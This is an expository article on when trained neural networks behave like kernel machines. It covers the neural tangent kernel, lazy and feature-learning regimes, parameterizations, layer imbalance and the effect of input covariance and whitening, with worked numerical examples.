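# When a trained neural network acts as a kernel machine, and how the covariance of its inputs changes the answer

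## Neural networks, tangent kernels and input covariance

A neural network is a function f(x) with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. A kernel method is an older and simpler kind of learner. It stores the training examples, compares a new input with each of them using a fixed similarity function (the kernel), and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. Theorists understand kernel methods well enough to forecast their test error on some real image datasets from a few statistics of the data, as Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) did in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They have no comparably general account of neural networks, so it helps to know when a trained network computes the same function as a kernel method.

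Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that while gradient descent trains a network, one kernel, which they named the neural tangent kernel, determines how the predictions change at every moment. Unlike the kernel in a kernel method, it usually changes during training. How much it changes, and when, depends on the network's width, the size of its starting weights and the covariance of the training inputs, meaning how much each input feature varies and which features vary together.

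### How training moves a prediction

Take P training examples, each an input x_i of D numbers with a target y_i that is a single number, and write θ for the full list of parameters. The squared-error loss is E = ½ ∑_i (y_i − f(x_i))². Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers E fastest. In the limit of very small steps it becomes a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∂E/∂θ, known as gradient flow. Three lines lead from there to the predictions:

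dθ/dt = ∑_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ∂f(x_i)/∂θ

df(x)/dt = ∂f(x)/∂θ · dθ/dt

df(x)/dt = ∑_i K(x, x_i, t) (y_i − f(x_i)), with K(x, x′, t) = ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

The first line differentiates the loss, the second applies the chain rule, and the third substitutes the first into the second. K is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs. The input x need not be in the training set. If K(x, x_1) = 2 and the output on x_1 is 0.5 too low, that example contributes 1 to the rate of change of the prediction on x. If K(x, x_1) = 0, correcting the error on x_1 has no effect on the prediction on x at that moment. Including a learning rate or averaging the loss over the P examples only rescales time.

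The derivation holds for any differentiable network, but K is still hard to work with. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same three-line derivation and lists the difficulties: K is a sum over every parameter, it changes as the parameters change, and it depends on the random starting weights.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is the standard way to fit data with a fixed kernel. Let K also stand for the P × P matrix of values K(x_i, x_j), let k(x) be the row of values K(x, x_i), and let y be the column of targets. The prediction is

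f(x) = k(x) K⁻¹ y.

Karkada and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, a slightly more general version that adds a constant to the diagonal of K before inverting it, so that the fit need not pass exactly through noisy targets. With or without the constant, multiplying the inverse by y gives one number α_i per training example, and the prediction is ∑_i α_i K(x, x_i). The α_i depend only on the training data, and a new input x affects the prediction only through the similarities K(x, x_i). A function of this form is called a kernel predictor, or kernel machine.

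A network whose tangent kernel stays constant during training ends up with this formula. Its training errors e = y − f obey de/dt = −Ke, so they decay as exp(−Kt). Integrating the resulting changes in f(x) over all time gives f_0(x) + k(x) K⁻¹ (y − f_0), where f_0 is the untrained network. If the untrained outputs are close to zero, this is approximately kernel regression.

If the kernel does change, one can still integrate the equation for df/dt over the whole of training, and the result is exact:

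f(x) = f_0(x) + ∑_i ∫ K(x, x_i, t) (y_i − f(x_i, t)) dt.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, writes any model trained by gradient flow as a kernel predictor. The kernel is the tangent kernel accumulated along the path of training, and the coefficient for example i is the average error on that example, weighted by K(x, x_i, t). The coefficient therefore depends on the query x, which Domingos notes is not true of typical kernel machines. If coefficients may depend on x, any function g can be written in kernel form with a single training example, using the coefficient g(x)/K(x, x_1) wherever the kernel is not zero. Because the theorem covers every model trained by gradient flow, it cannot be used to separate networks that behave like a kernel method from networks that do not. The stricter definition, which requires coefficients that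 do not depend on x, can be used to separate them.

### Three ways training can end

The stricter definition has two natural candidates for the kernel, the one at the start of training and the one at the end, which leaves three possible outcomes.

- The network ends as the initial-kernel predictor, which is kernel regression with the tangent kernel computed before training. This happens when the kernel barely changes, as it does in very wide networks with the usual scaling of the weights. Such training is "lazy".
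- The network ends as the final-kernel predictor, which is kernel regression with the tangent kernel computed after training. The kernel has changed substantially in response to the data (the feature-learning or "rich" regime), and yet a single fixed kernel reproduces the finished function.
- The network ends as neither. The kernel was still changing shape while the predictions formed, and neither snapshot accounts for the result.

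Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that the middle outcome occurs, to good approximation, in a large class of networks with small starting weights and approximately whitened inputs (defined below).

A network that exactly fits its training data agrees with both predictors on the training examples, provided K is invertible, so the outcomes can be distinguished only on other inputs. When the kernel hardly changes during training, the initial and final predictors nearly coincide, so a good match with the final kernel is informative only where the initial kernel fails. The final-kernel predictor cannot replace training, because obtaining the final kernel requires training the network, but it is useful for describing what the network has learned.

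### A kernel in closed form

The smallest network with a kernel that can change is the two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, where W is an N × D matrix of first-layer weights and a is a list of N output weights. The gradient with respect to a is Wx, and the derivative with respect to the entry W_nj is a_n x_j. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and summing gives

K(x, x′) = xᵀ (WᵀW + |a|² I) x′.

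The output is linear in x but involves products of weights from the two layers, so the kernel can change during training. In their review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) distinguish linearity in the data from linearity in the parameters. Deep linear networks are linear in the data but nonlinear in the parameters, while lazy networks are nonlinear in the data but effectively linear in the parameters. Ordinary linear regression, f(x) = w·x, is linear in both, so its tangent kernel remains x·x′ throughout training.

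The term |a|² I treats every input direction alike, and training can change only its size. WᵀW is a full D × D matrix, which training can stretch along directions that matter for the task. Suppose there are two input features and one training example, x_1 = (1, 1) with target 1. If WᵀW is a multiple of the identity, kernel regression weights the two features equally and predicts 0.5 for the input (1, 0). If instead W has grown along the first feature only, so that WᵀW has diagonal entries 3 and 0, and |a|² = 3, then the bracket has diagonal entries 6 and 3. The prediction for (1, 0) rises to 6/9, or about 0.67, although both kernels fit the training example perfectly.

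The kernel of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer has the same two parts. The part from the output weights compares the hidden units' activations on the two inputs, and the part from the first-layer weights is x·x′ times a factor that depends on which units respond to both. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) reports experiments on such networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. On a binary classification task, the part from the output weights became more aligned with the labels, while the part from the first-layer weights changed equally in all directions.

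### Kernel-target alignment and homogeneity

To track such a turn in a network of any size, Atanasov and colleagues use the kernel-target alignment

yᵀKy / (|K| |y|²),

where |K| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two training examples and y = (1, −1), the identity matrix scores 0.71. The matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it equals yyᵀ and scores 1, the maximum, and the matrix of all ones scores 0. Doubling K leaves the score unchanged, so the measure registers the kernel's shape and ignores its size. It is a single number, though. A kernel can change in ways that leave yᵀKy/|K| the same, and a flat alignment curve is therefore good evidence that the kernel has stopped turning, but not proof.

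For many networks, the size of the initial tangent kernel scales as a power of the size of the starting weights. A network is homogeneous of degree κ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^κ. Linear and ReLU networks with L weight layers and no bias terms (added constants) are homogeneous of degree L. Tanh networks are not homogeneous, although tanh is close to linear for small inputs. Each gradient of a homogeneous network scales as c^(κ−1), so the tangent kernel, a product of two gradients, scales as c^(2κ−2). With starting weights of scale σ, the initial output f_0 is therefore of order σ^L and the initial kernel of order σ^(2L−2). For three layers and σ = 0.1, these are about 0.001 and 0.0001. Small starting weights make f_0 negligible, but they also make the early kernel so small that predictions change very slowly at first.

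### Input covariance, whitening and natural images

For inputs with mean zero, the covariance matrix is Σ = (1/P) ∑_i x_i x_iᵀ. Σ without an index always means the covariance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and its other entries are the covariances between features. The projections of the inputs onto its eigenvectors are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In a linear network that learns a linear target, the training inputs affect the gradients only through Σ.

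Whitening is a linear transformation that equalizes these variances. For example, the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have a covariance matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with variance 4.5, and the perpendicular direction (1, −1), with variance 0.5. Whitening expresses each point in these two directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, √4.5 or √0.5. The four points become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). They now form a square, and their covariance matrix is the identity.

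Atanasov and colleagues also whiten partially, by raising every eigenvalue of the input covariance to a power p between 0 and 1, where p = 1 leaves the data raw and p = 0 whitens them fully. In the example, the ratio of the two variances is 9 for the raw data and 3 at p = ½.

When there are fewer examples than features, as is often the case, some eigenvalues of the input covariance are zero, and the inputs count as whitened if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. With P linearly independent examples in more than P dimensions, whitening makes the training inputs mutually perpendicular and equally long, which removes all similarity between them. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that whitening can reduce or even prevent generalization.

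Inputs are anisotropic when their variance differs strongly between directions. This affects training even in linear regression, where the error along a direction of variance v shrinks as e^(−vt) if the loss is averaged over examples. In the four-point example, the error along the diagonal shrinks at nine times the rate of the error across it, whereas after whitening both shrink at the same rate. Karkada and colleagues summarize anisotropy with the effective dimension Tr[Σ]²/Tr[Σ²], where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals D for fully whitened data and 1.2, out of a possible 2, for the four raw points.

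Natural images are strongly anisotropic. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so coarse patterns carry most of the variance and fine detail very little. The classical estimate is that power falls as 1/f² with spatial frequency f. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) explains that ranking the covariance eigenvalues by size changes the exponent, because the number of frequencies below f grows as f². The i-th largest eigenvalue therefore falls roughly as 1/i.

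Measured spectra are somewhat steeper. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fitted the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. The eigenvalues decay as i^(−1.29) over the first hundred ranks and as i^(−1.35) over ranks 11 to 200. On the first fit, the hundredth direction has about 1/380 of the variance of the leading one, so linear regression would need about 380 times as long to remove an error along it. A pure power law with that exponent over all 3,072 directions would have an effective dimension of only about 10.

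## When the tangent kernel stays fixed during training

A trained network ends up as the predictor defined by its initial tangent kernel when most of the loss disappears before the network's output gradients, and therefore its tangent kernel, change much. Whether this happens depends on the relative sizes of the network's output, initial weights and targets. Width matters only through its effect on these sizes.

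### The lazy criterion

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a condition by comparing what one small gradient step does to the loss with what it does to the gradients. Let f_0 be the outputs on the training set before training, y the targets, Df the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and D²f the second derivatives, with |·| for the size of each. A step of size η lowers the loss E by a fraction of about η|∇E|²/E. It moves the parameters a distance η|∇E|, which changes Df by a fraction of at most η|∇E| |D²f|/|Df|. Training is lazy when the fractional fall in the loss far exceeds the fractional change in Df. For the squared-error loss, this holds whenever

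R = |f_0 − y| · |D²f| / |Df|² ≪ 1.

The kernel matrix on the training set is Df Dfᵀ, so |Df|² measures the size of the kernel. R is the distance to the targets times the curvature of the network, divided by the size of the kernel. Chizat and colleagues note that a small R is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training.

### A worked example with two weights

Take a network with two weights a and w, one training example and the output

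f = α(aw − u0²).

Both weights start at u0, and the target is 1. Subtracting u0² makes the initial output zero, and α sets the output scale. The gradients are ∂f/∂a = αw and ∂f/∂w = αa, so the tangent kernel is a single number,

K = α²(a² + w²),

which starts at 2α²u0². The two weights start equal and always have the same velocity, so a = w throughout. Training ends when f = 1, which means aw = u0² + 1/α. At that point a² + w² = 2(u0² + 1/α), and therefore

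K_final / K_initial = 1 + 1/(αu0²).

If αu0² = 100, training changes the kernel by 1%. If αu0² = 0.01, training multiplies it by 101.

By the same algebra, the ratio K/K_initial is 1 + f/c throughout training, where c = αu0². When c = 100, the kernel has grown by only 0.5% by the time the loss has fallen by three quarters (f = 0.5). When c = 0.01, the kernel has already doubled by the time the loss has fallen by just 2% (f = 0.01).

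The speed of training also changes. The output obeys df/dt = 2α(c + f)(1 − f) and reaches half the target at time ln(2 + 1/c)/(2α(1 + c)). With c = 0.01 this is about 2.3/α, whereas training with the kernel frozen at its initial value would take ln 2/(2αc), or about 35/α. With c = 100 the two times agree to within half a percent.

The criterion leads to the same conclusion. The matrix of second derivatives has size α, the squared gradient has size 2α²u0², and the distance to the target is 1, so R = 1/(2αu0²), which is exactly half the relative change of the kernel.

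The kernel in this example is one number, so it can change only in size. Multiplying K by a constant doesn't change the prediction of kernel regression, so a network with many inputs departs from its initial-kernel predictor only if the kernel also changes shape. A small R rules out both kinds of change.

Subtracting u0² is essential, because f = αaw would otherwise start at c. With c = 100, training would have to lower the output from 100 to 1, which would shrink the kernel to a hundredth of its starting value and make R about 0.5. A large output scale produces lazy training only if the starting output stays comparable to the targets. Chizat and colleagues ensure this either by subtracting the untrained function from the network or by pairing every hidden unit with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that the two cancel at the start.

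### How long the approximation lasts

Chizat and colleagues compared the network with its linearization, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which has a constant kernel. If the network's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by α keeps the gap between the two models of order 1/α over any fixed training time.

A guarantee that holds until convergence also requires that Df have full rank, so that the linearized network can fit any targets, and that α exceed a threshold that grows as the inverse cube of the smallest singular value of Df. The covariance of the inputs affects this threshold because the squared singular values of Df are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. In a linear network whose starting kernel is a multiple of x·x′, these eigenvalues are proportional to the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. In CIFAR-10, the hundredth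 direction has 1/380 of the variance of the first. If the weakest direction has this ratio to the strongest, the smallest singular value is about 19 times smaller than it would be if all directions had the variance of the strongest, and the threshold for α is about 7,400 times higher. This is a worst-case bound, and networks may well be lazy far below it. The threshold depends on variance for a general reason, though: an error along a direction with little variance takes long to disappear, which leaves more time for the gradients to change.

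A lazy network with too few parameters to fit the targets can settle in a local minimum worse than what the same network reaches from small starting weights. Chizat and colleagues observed this in a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs.

### Why very wide networks are lazy

Users of wide networks do not normally multiply the output by a large constant, and the initial output is usually about as large as the targets. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) traces laziness in this setting to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. The paper also bounds how much the kernel can change when the model is only approximately linear. If the Hessian's size stays below ε everywhere within a distance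 d of the starting weights, then no entry of the kernel changes by more than order εd in that region.

Their simplest case is a network with N hidden units and a single input number,

f(x) = (1/√N) ∑_i v_i φ(w_i x),

where φ is a smooth nonlinearity, the output weights v_i are fixed at +1 or −1, and the w_i start as standard normal random numbers. Each w_i appears in only one term, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries v_i φ″(w_i x) x²/√N. The size of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, which here is of order 1/√N. The gradient also has entries of order 1/√N, but its size is the root of the sum of N squares, which is of order 1. With N = 10,000, the Hessian has a size of about 0.01 and the gradient a size of about 1.

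Liu and colleagues argue that the common explanation of lazy training, that the weights barely move, depends on how one measures the movement. Each weight moves by about 1/√N, but the whole weight vector must move at least |f_0 − y| divided by the largest gradient size, and this minimum distance does not shrink with width. For example, if 10,000 weights each move by 0.01, the vector moves a distance of 1. The kernel stays nearly constant over this distance because the network's output is nearly linear in its weights.

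Liu and colleagues also distinguish this route to laziness from rescaling the output. Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which makes the factor |f_0 − y| in R small. A wide network leaves |f_0 − y| at order 1 and reduces |D²f|/|Df|² instead. Chizat and colleagues analyzed wide two-layer networks in a separate calculation, so the two groups disagree about why laziness occurs, not about the criterion for it.

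If a wide network's output passes through a nonlinearity, the Hessian does not vanish as the width grows, and the tangent kernel can change during training. Suppose g is a wide network with a constant kernel K_g, and f applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to the output of g. The kernel of f on an input x is K_g times the squared slope of the sigmoid at g(x). The slope is 0.25 at g = 0 and about 0.105 at g = 2, so as training raises g(x) from 0 to 2, the kernel falls to about 18% of its starting value, at any width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also generally prevents the network from being nearly linear in its parameters. Liu and colleagues constructed wide, non-lazy networks that gradient descent provably trains to the optimum, so fast and reliable convergence is not evidence of lazy training.

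### Width, output scale and γ0

A network can also stay non-lazy at infinite width without a bottleneck or a nonlinear output. For two-layer networks that multiply the sum over N hidden units by a factor α(N), Chizat and colleagues bounded the average of R, up to a constant, by 1/√N + 1/(N α(N)). Both terms vanish as N grows if α(N) = 1/√N, but the second term stays at 1 if α(N) = 1/N, so the bound no longer implies laziness.

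The theory of wide networks summarizes such choices in one number, the richness γ0. For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/(γ0 N)) ∑_n a_n φ(w_n·x), with learning rate γ0² N,

where all weights a_n and w_n start at order 1. This learning rate gives the network the same initial speed of learning for every γ0. Setting γ0 = 1/√N gives an output factor of 1/√N and a learning rate of 1, which is the NTK parameterization. Setting γ0 = 1 gives an output factor of 1/N and a learning rate of N, which is the mean-field parameterization.

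The effect on the kernel is easiest to see with linear units, the single input x = 1 and the target 1. Including the learning rate, the kernel is K = (1/N) ∑ (a_n² + w_n²), which starts near 2 for standard normal weights. Training moves the weights at the rates

da_n/dt = γ0 (1 − f) w_n, dw_n/dt = γ0 (1 − f) a_n.

Differentiating K gives dK/dt = 4γ0² f (1 − f), while df/dt = K(1 − f). Dividing one equation by the other and integrating from an initial output of zero yields K² = K_initial² + 4γ0² f², and at the end of training

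K_final / K_initial = √(1 + γ0²).

In the NTK parameterization with N = 10,000, γ0 is 0.01 and the kernel grows by 0.005%. In the mean-field parameterization, the kernel grows by 41% at any large width, and with γ0 = 10 it grows tenfold.

| Parameterization | Output factor | Learning rate | γ0 | Relative movement of each weight | Relative change of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/√N | 1 | 1/√N | order 1/√N | order 1/N |
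| Mean-field | 1/N | N | 1 | order 1 | order 1 |
| Small γ0, held fixed as N grows | 1/(γ0 N) | γ0² N | γ0 | order γ0 | order γ0² |

The kernel changes by order γ0², although each weight moves by order γ0. About half of the hidden units start with a_n and w_n of the same sign. Their weights grow while those of the other half shrink, so the effects on the kernel cancel to first order. In the two-weight example, the weights start equal, so nothing cancels and the kernel changes more readily. The bound of Liu and colleagues allows a change of order 1/√N.

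Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified all schemes in which the weight multipliers, the initial weight sizes and the learning rate are powers of the width. Some of these schemes are unstable (the activations or outputs blow up), and in others the function does not change in finite time. Yang and Hu proved that in the infinite-width limit of every remaining scheme, either the activations in the last hidden layer change during training or the function evolves by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

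The NTK parameterization is in the kernel regime. So is the standard parameterization, PyTorch's default, because it needs a learning rate proportional to 1/N to remain stable. The theorem applies to the infinite-width limit at a training time that does not grow with width, so it does not imply that a standard network of ordinary width is lazy.

Yang and Hu also proposed the maximal update parameterization, which lets every layer change as much as possible without instability. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field parameterization. In deeper networks, the output weights start at a typical size of 1/N, the weights between hidden layers at 1/√N and the input weights at order 1. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which transform the gradient before each update. For these optimizers, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear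 version of the kernel regime, so the kernel regression formula does not directly apply.

Xu and Ziyin (2025), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the weights moved relative to their starting size. Under the NTK scaling, this relative distance fell with width N as N^(−0.47), close to the predicted N^(−0.5). They also put the same initialization into either regime by adjusting the output factor and the learning rate.

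At a fixed width, the output multiplier alone can determine whether the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1 (γ0 = 10), the weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30 (γ0 of about 0.03), the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, likewise describe the regime of an infinitely wide network as depending on initialization scale, learning rate and width together.

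### Whether a lazy network learns features

In Yang and Hu's theorem, the kernel limit is one without feature learning. Simon and colleagues agree, arguing that feature learning requires at least a change in the hidden activations on a given input, and that these activations do not change in this limit. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the conclusion in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They accept that the change in each hidden unit shrinks to zero as width grows, but argue that the many small changes add up, so the last hidden layer as a whole still changes. They define features statistically, through the inner product of the layer's activations on two inputs, and offer a proof that this inner product changes during training with probability 1.

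Yang and Hu computed word embeddings (vectors that represent words) in the kernel limit and found them essentially random. St-Arnaud and colleagues also question this evidence, arguing that the embeddings of different words were unrelated from the start because the network had a single hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and received each word as a separate coordinate. With ReLU units and two hidden layers, the activations on different words correlate before any training.

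This argument for feature learning has several weaknesses. St-Arnaud and colleagues sum the inner product over all N units without dividing by N. If each activation is of order 1 and changes by order 1/√N, the sum is of order N and its change is of order 1, so the relative change falls as 1/N. The tangent kernel in the NTK parameterization contains the sum divided by N, so it can stay constant while the undivided sum changes. The correlations that exist before training come from the architecture and the random weights and do not depend on the targets. Yang and Hu's theorem covers deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, so it does not rest on the word-embedding example.

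The reported experiment does not clearly show lazy behaviour either. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a text dataset at widths of 10,000 and 30,000. At the larger width, the average size of the change in the last hidden layer was 10.6, up from 4.9, and the largest change in a single unit was 0.138, up from 0.096. In the lazy limit, the change in the whole layer should stay roughly constant as width grows and the change in a single unit should shrink, so these networks had probably not reached it. The dispute is about the meaning of "feature" and does not affect whether the network ends training as the initial-kernel predictor.

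### Small starting weights

At a fixed width and output factor, shrinking the starting weights moves a network out of the lazy regime. In a homogeneous network with L weight layers, multiplying all starting weights by σ has the same effect on R as multiplying the output by σ^L. In the two-weight example with α = 1, changing u0 from 10 to 0.1 reduces αu0² from 100 to 0.01, and the kernel grows by a factor of 101 during training instead of by 1%.

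In the wide linear model above, starting weights of size σ and a target of size s change the result to

K_final / K_initial = √(1 + (γ0 s/σ²)²).

Width and starting scale can therefore compensate for each other. In the NTK parameterization, a network with N = 10,000 has γ0 = 0.01. If σ = 0.1 and s = 1, then γ0 s/σ² = 1 and the kernel grows by 41%, as it does in the mean-field parameterization with σ = 1. Widening the network to a million units reduces the growth to 0.5%.

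Small weights have to grow by a large factor before the network's output reaches the target, and the tangent kernel grows with them. In a homogeneous network with L layers that all grow together, the kernel ends at order s^(2−2/L) for a target of size s, whatever the initial weight scale σ. With three layers, σ = 0.1 and s = 1, it grows from about 0.0001 to about 1. This growth doesn't determine whether the kernel's shape changes, and a kernel that settles into its final shape early can still give a kernel predictor at the end of training.

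Large starting weights have the opposite effect only if the initial output remains bounded. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, two-layer ReLU networks with paired units became lazy as the starting weights grew, and their test error rose to that of the linearized network. Raising α also lowered the accuracy of a deep image classifier on CIFAR-10.

### Unequal layer scales

Two layers can start with the same product but very different individual sizes, and this too affects how much the kernel changes. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analysed a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a w·x, where a is a number and w a vector. If g stands for the vector ∑_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i, gradient flow gives da/dt = w·g and dw/dt = a g. Both a² and |w|² then change at the rate 2a w·g, so their difference

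δ = a² − |w|²

stays constant during training, whatever the inputs are. The kernel is xᵀ(a² I + w wᵀ)x′. Three starting points show what δ does when the inputs are whitened, in two dimensions, and the target is the direction (1, 0) with size 1.

- **Balanced** (δ = 0). Let a = 0.1 and w = (0, 0.1). The bracket in the kernel starts with diagonal entries 0.01 and 0.02. Training ends at a = 1 and w = (1, 0), where the entries are 2 and 1. The kernel has grown about a hundredfold and now favours the target direction.
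- **Upstream** (δ > 0). Let a = 10 and w = 0. Training only has to bring w to (0.1, 0), and the diagonal entries go from 100 and 100 to about 100.02 and 100.01. The kernel is practically constant, although w has turned completely towards the target.
- **Downstream** (δ < 0). Let a = 0 and w = (6, 8). The kernel initially responds only along w. Training quickly fits the part of the target that lies in this direction, which removes 36% of the loss. It then has to rotate w, a process that starts out more than 20,000 times slower. By the end the kernel has turned to the target direction.

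The rotation in the downstream case is long because a single hidden unit has only one direction. With many hidden units, the first layer can cover all directions from the start, and if its weights are large, the kernel barely needs to change. Kunin and colleagues conclude that rapid feature learning in linear networks occurs only when the starting weights are balanced.

Nonlinear networks behave differently. Kunin and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a narrow network of the same type. With two-dimensional inputs and a small overall scale, the weight vectors lined up with the narrow network's from an upstream start but not from a downstream one. With 100-dimensional inputs, an upstream start also gave the lowest test loss.

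The form of the kernel suggests why. In a linear network, the direction of a small first-layer weight vector w_n hardly affects the kernel, because the term a² I dominates. In a ReLU network, the direction of w_n determines which inputs activate the unit, so the kernel changes shape when a small w_n turns quickly, even if its length contributes almost nothing.

### Exact solutions and the inputs they need

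A few linear networks can be solved exactly across the whole range from lazy to feature-learning behaviour, but each solution restricts the inputs. Kunin and colleagues solved the one-unit network for whitened inputs, XᵀX = I, where X is the matrix of training inputs. Then dw/dt = a(β* − a w), where β* is the target vector. So w stays in the plane that contains its starting value and β*, and two numbers describe the training, a|w| and the cosine of the angle between w and β*.

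With a general covariance, the second term becomes a multiple of Σw. Σw usually points out of the plane, and Σ²w points in yet another direction, so two numbers are no longer enough.

Xu and Ziyin solved the two-layer linear network for any width and any starting weights when all training inputs are multiples of one vector. The input covariance then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the inputs are trivially whitened. The squared speed of learning is the sum of a term that depends on the starting weights and the inputs, which Xu and Ziyin attribute to kernel learning, and a term that depends on the correlation between inputs and targets, which they attribute to feature learning. In the units of the wide linear model with σ = 1, these terms are 1 and γ0² s², the same two terms under the root in the formula for the kernel's growth.

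The solution also describes how the weights of the two layers align during training. The cosine between the output weight vector and the first-layer weight vector starts near zero in a wide random network and, for a target of size 1, ends at γ0/√(1 + γ0²). This final value is 0.71 in the mean-field parameterization and 0.01 in the NTK parameterization with N = 10,000. Xu and Ziyin found qualitatively similar curves for ReLU, sigmoid and other nonlinear units. If the initial output is much too large, the layers become less aligned during training, a process they call learning by disalignment.

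*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact treatment to linear networks with several inputs, hidden units and outputs. Its starting weights have a prescribed imbalance between the layers. This imbalance is the difference between the squares of matching singular values in the two layers, and it generalizes δ. If the difference is 100 and the product of the two values is 1, the values are about 10 and 0.1. Simon and colleagues list this solution among those that require both simplifying assumptions about the data distribution and carefully chosen starting weights. The classical solution on that list, by Saxe and colleagues, assumes whitened inputs and starting weights aligned with the task.

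Xu and Ziyin suspect that a more general exact solution may be impossible. Their solution uses quantities that stay constant during training, such as δ, and for richer inputs the network may have far fewer such quantities than degrees of freedom.

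## When a changing kernel still yields a kernel predictor

A trained network can equal the kernel predictor built from its final tangent kernel even if that kernel grew a hundredfold during training. This happens when the kernel stops changing, except in overall scale, before the network has removed much of the training error. The argument starts from a formula for the learned function that is exact however the kernel changes.

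### The learned function as an integral over time

Let e_t = y − f_t be the column of training errors at time t, K_t the kernel matrix on the training set, and k_t(x) the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Under gradient flow,

de_t/dt = −K_t e_t and df_t(x)/dt = k_t(x) e_t.

The first equation is linear in the errors, so e_t = Φ_t e_0 for some matrix Φ_t that depends on the kernel at all times up to t. Integrating the second equation gives

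f(x) = f_0(x) + ∫ k_t(x) Φ_t dt (y − f_0),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If the kernel is constant, Φ_t is exp(−Kt).

For a changing kernel, Atanasov and colleagues replace Kt in the exponential by the accumulated kernel:

f(x) = f_0(x) + ∫ k_t(x) exp(−∫₀ᵗ K_s ds) dt (y − f_0).

This version is valid if the kernel matrices at different times commute (K_s K_t = K_t K_s). Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors, so the error along each eigenvector decays independently, at a rate given by its eigenvalue. *The Peano-Baker series* (Baake and Schlägel, 2010) reviews the general solution, an infinite series of nested integrals that keeps the matrices in time order. Baake and Schlägel also note that the exponential is still valid under the slightly weaker condition that K_t commutes with its integral up to time t.

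When the kernel changes during training, the final errors can depend on the order of the changes as well as on the accumulated kernel. Suppose two training examples have initial errors (1, 0). Kernel A has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of kernel B is 1. If A acts for one unit of time and then B for another, the errors end at (0.077, −0.059). In the reverse order, they end at (0.077, −0.432). The accumulated kernel is A + B in both cases, and using its exponential gives (0.110, −0.185), which matches neither result.

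There is another way to write the history integral that avoids the exponential. Suppose K_t is invertible, and let

r_t(x) = k_t(x) K_t⁻¹.

These are the weights with which kernel regression, using the kernel at time t, combines the training targets into a prediction for x. The two equations above imply df_t(x) = r_t(x) df_t, where df_t is the change in the outputs on the training set. Integrating, and subtracting the prediction that uses the final weights r_∞(x) throughout, gives

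f(x) − [f_0(x) + r_∞(x)(y − f_0)] = ∫ (r_t(x) − r_∞(x)) df_t.

The left side is the difference between the network and the final-kernel predictor. It accumulates only while the training outputs are changing and the regression weights still differ from their final values, so kernel changes that happen while the outputs are constant add nothing to it.

### Domingos's path kernel

Domingos calls the tangent kernel accumulated over training the path kernel. The predictor's coefficients are averages of the errors, weighted by the tangent kernel, so they depend on the query x.

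Suppose the error on one example is 1 during the first unit of time and 0.1 during the next. The example's coefficient is then 1 for a query whose kernel value with it is nonzero only in the first period, and 0.1 for a query whose kernel value with it is nonzero only in the second. The constant term, which is the untrained network's output, also varies with x. Atanasov and colleagues decline to call the construction a kernel method in the traditional sense because its coefficients depend on the query. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) make the same objection in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*.

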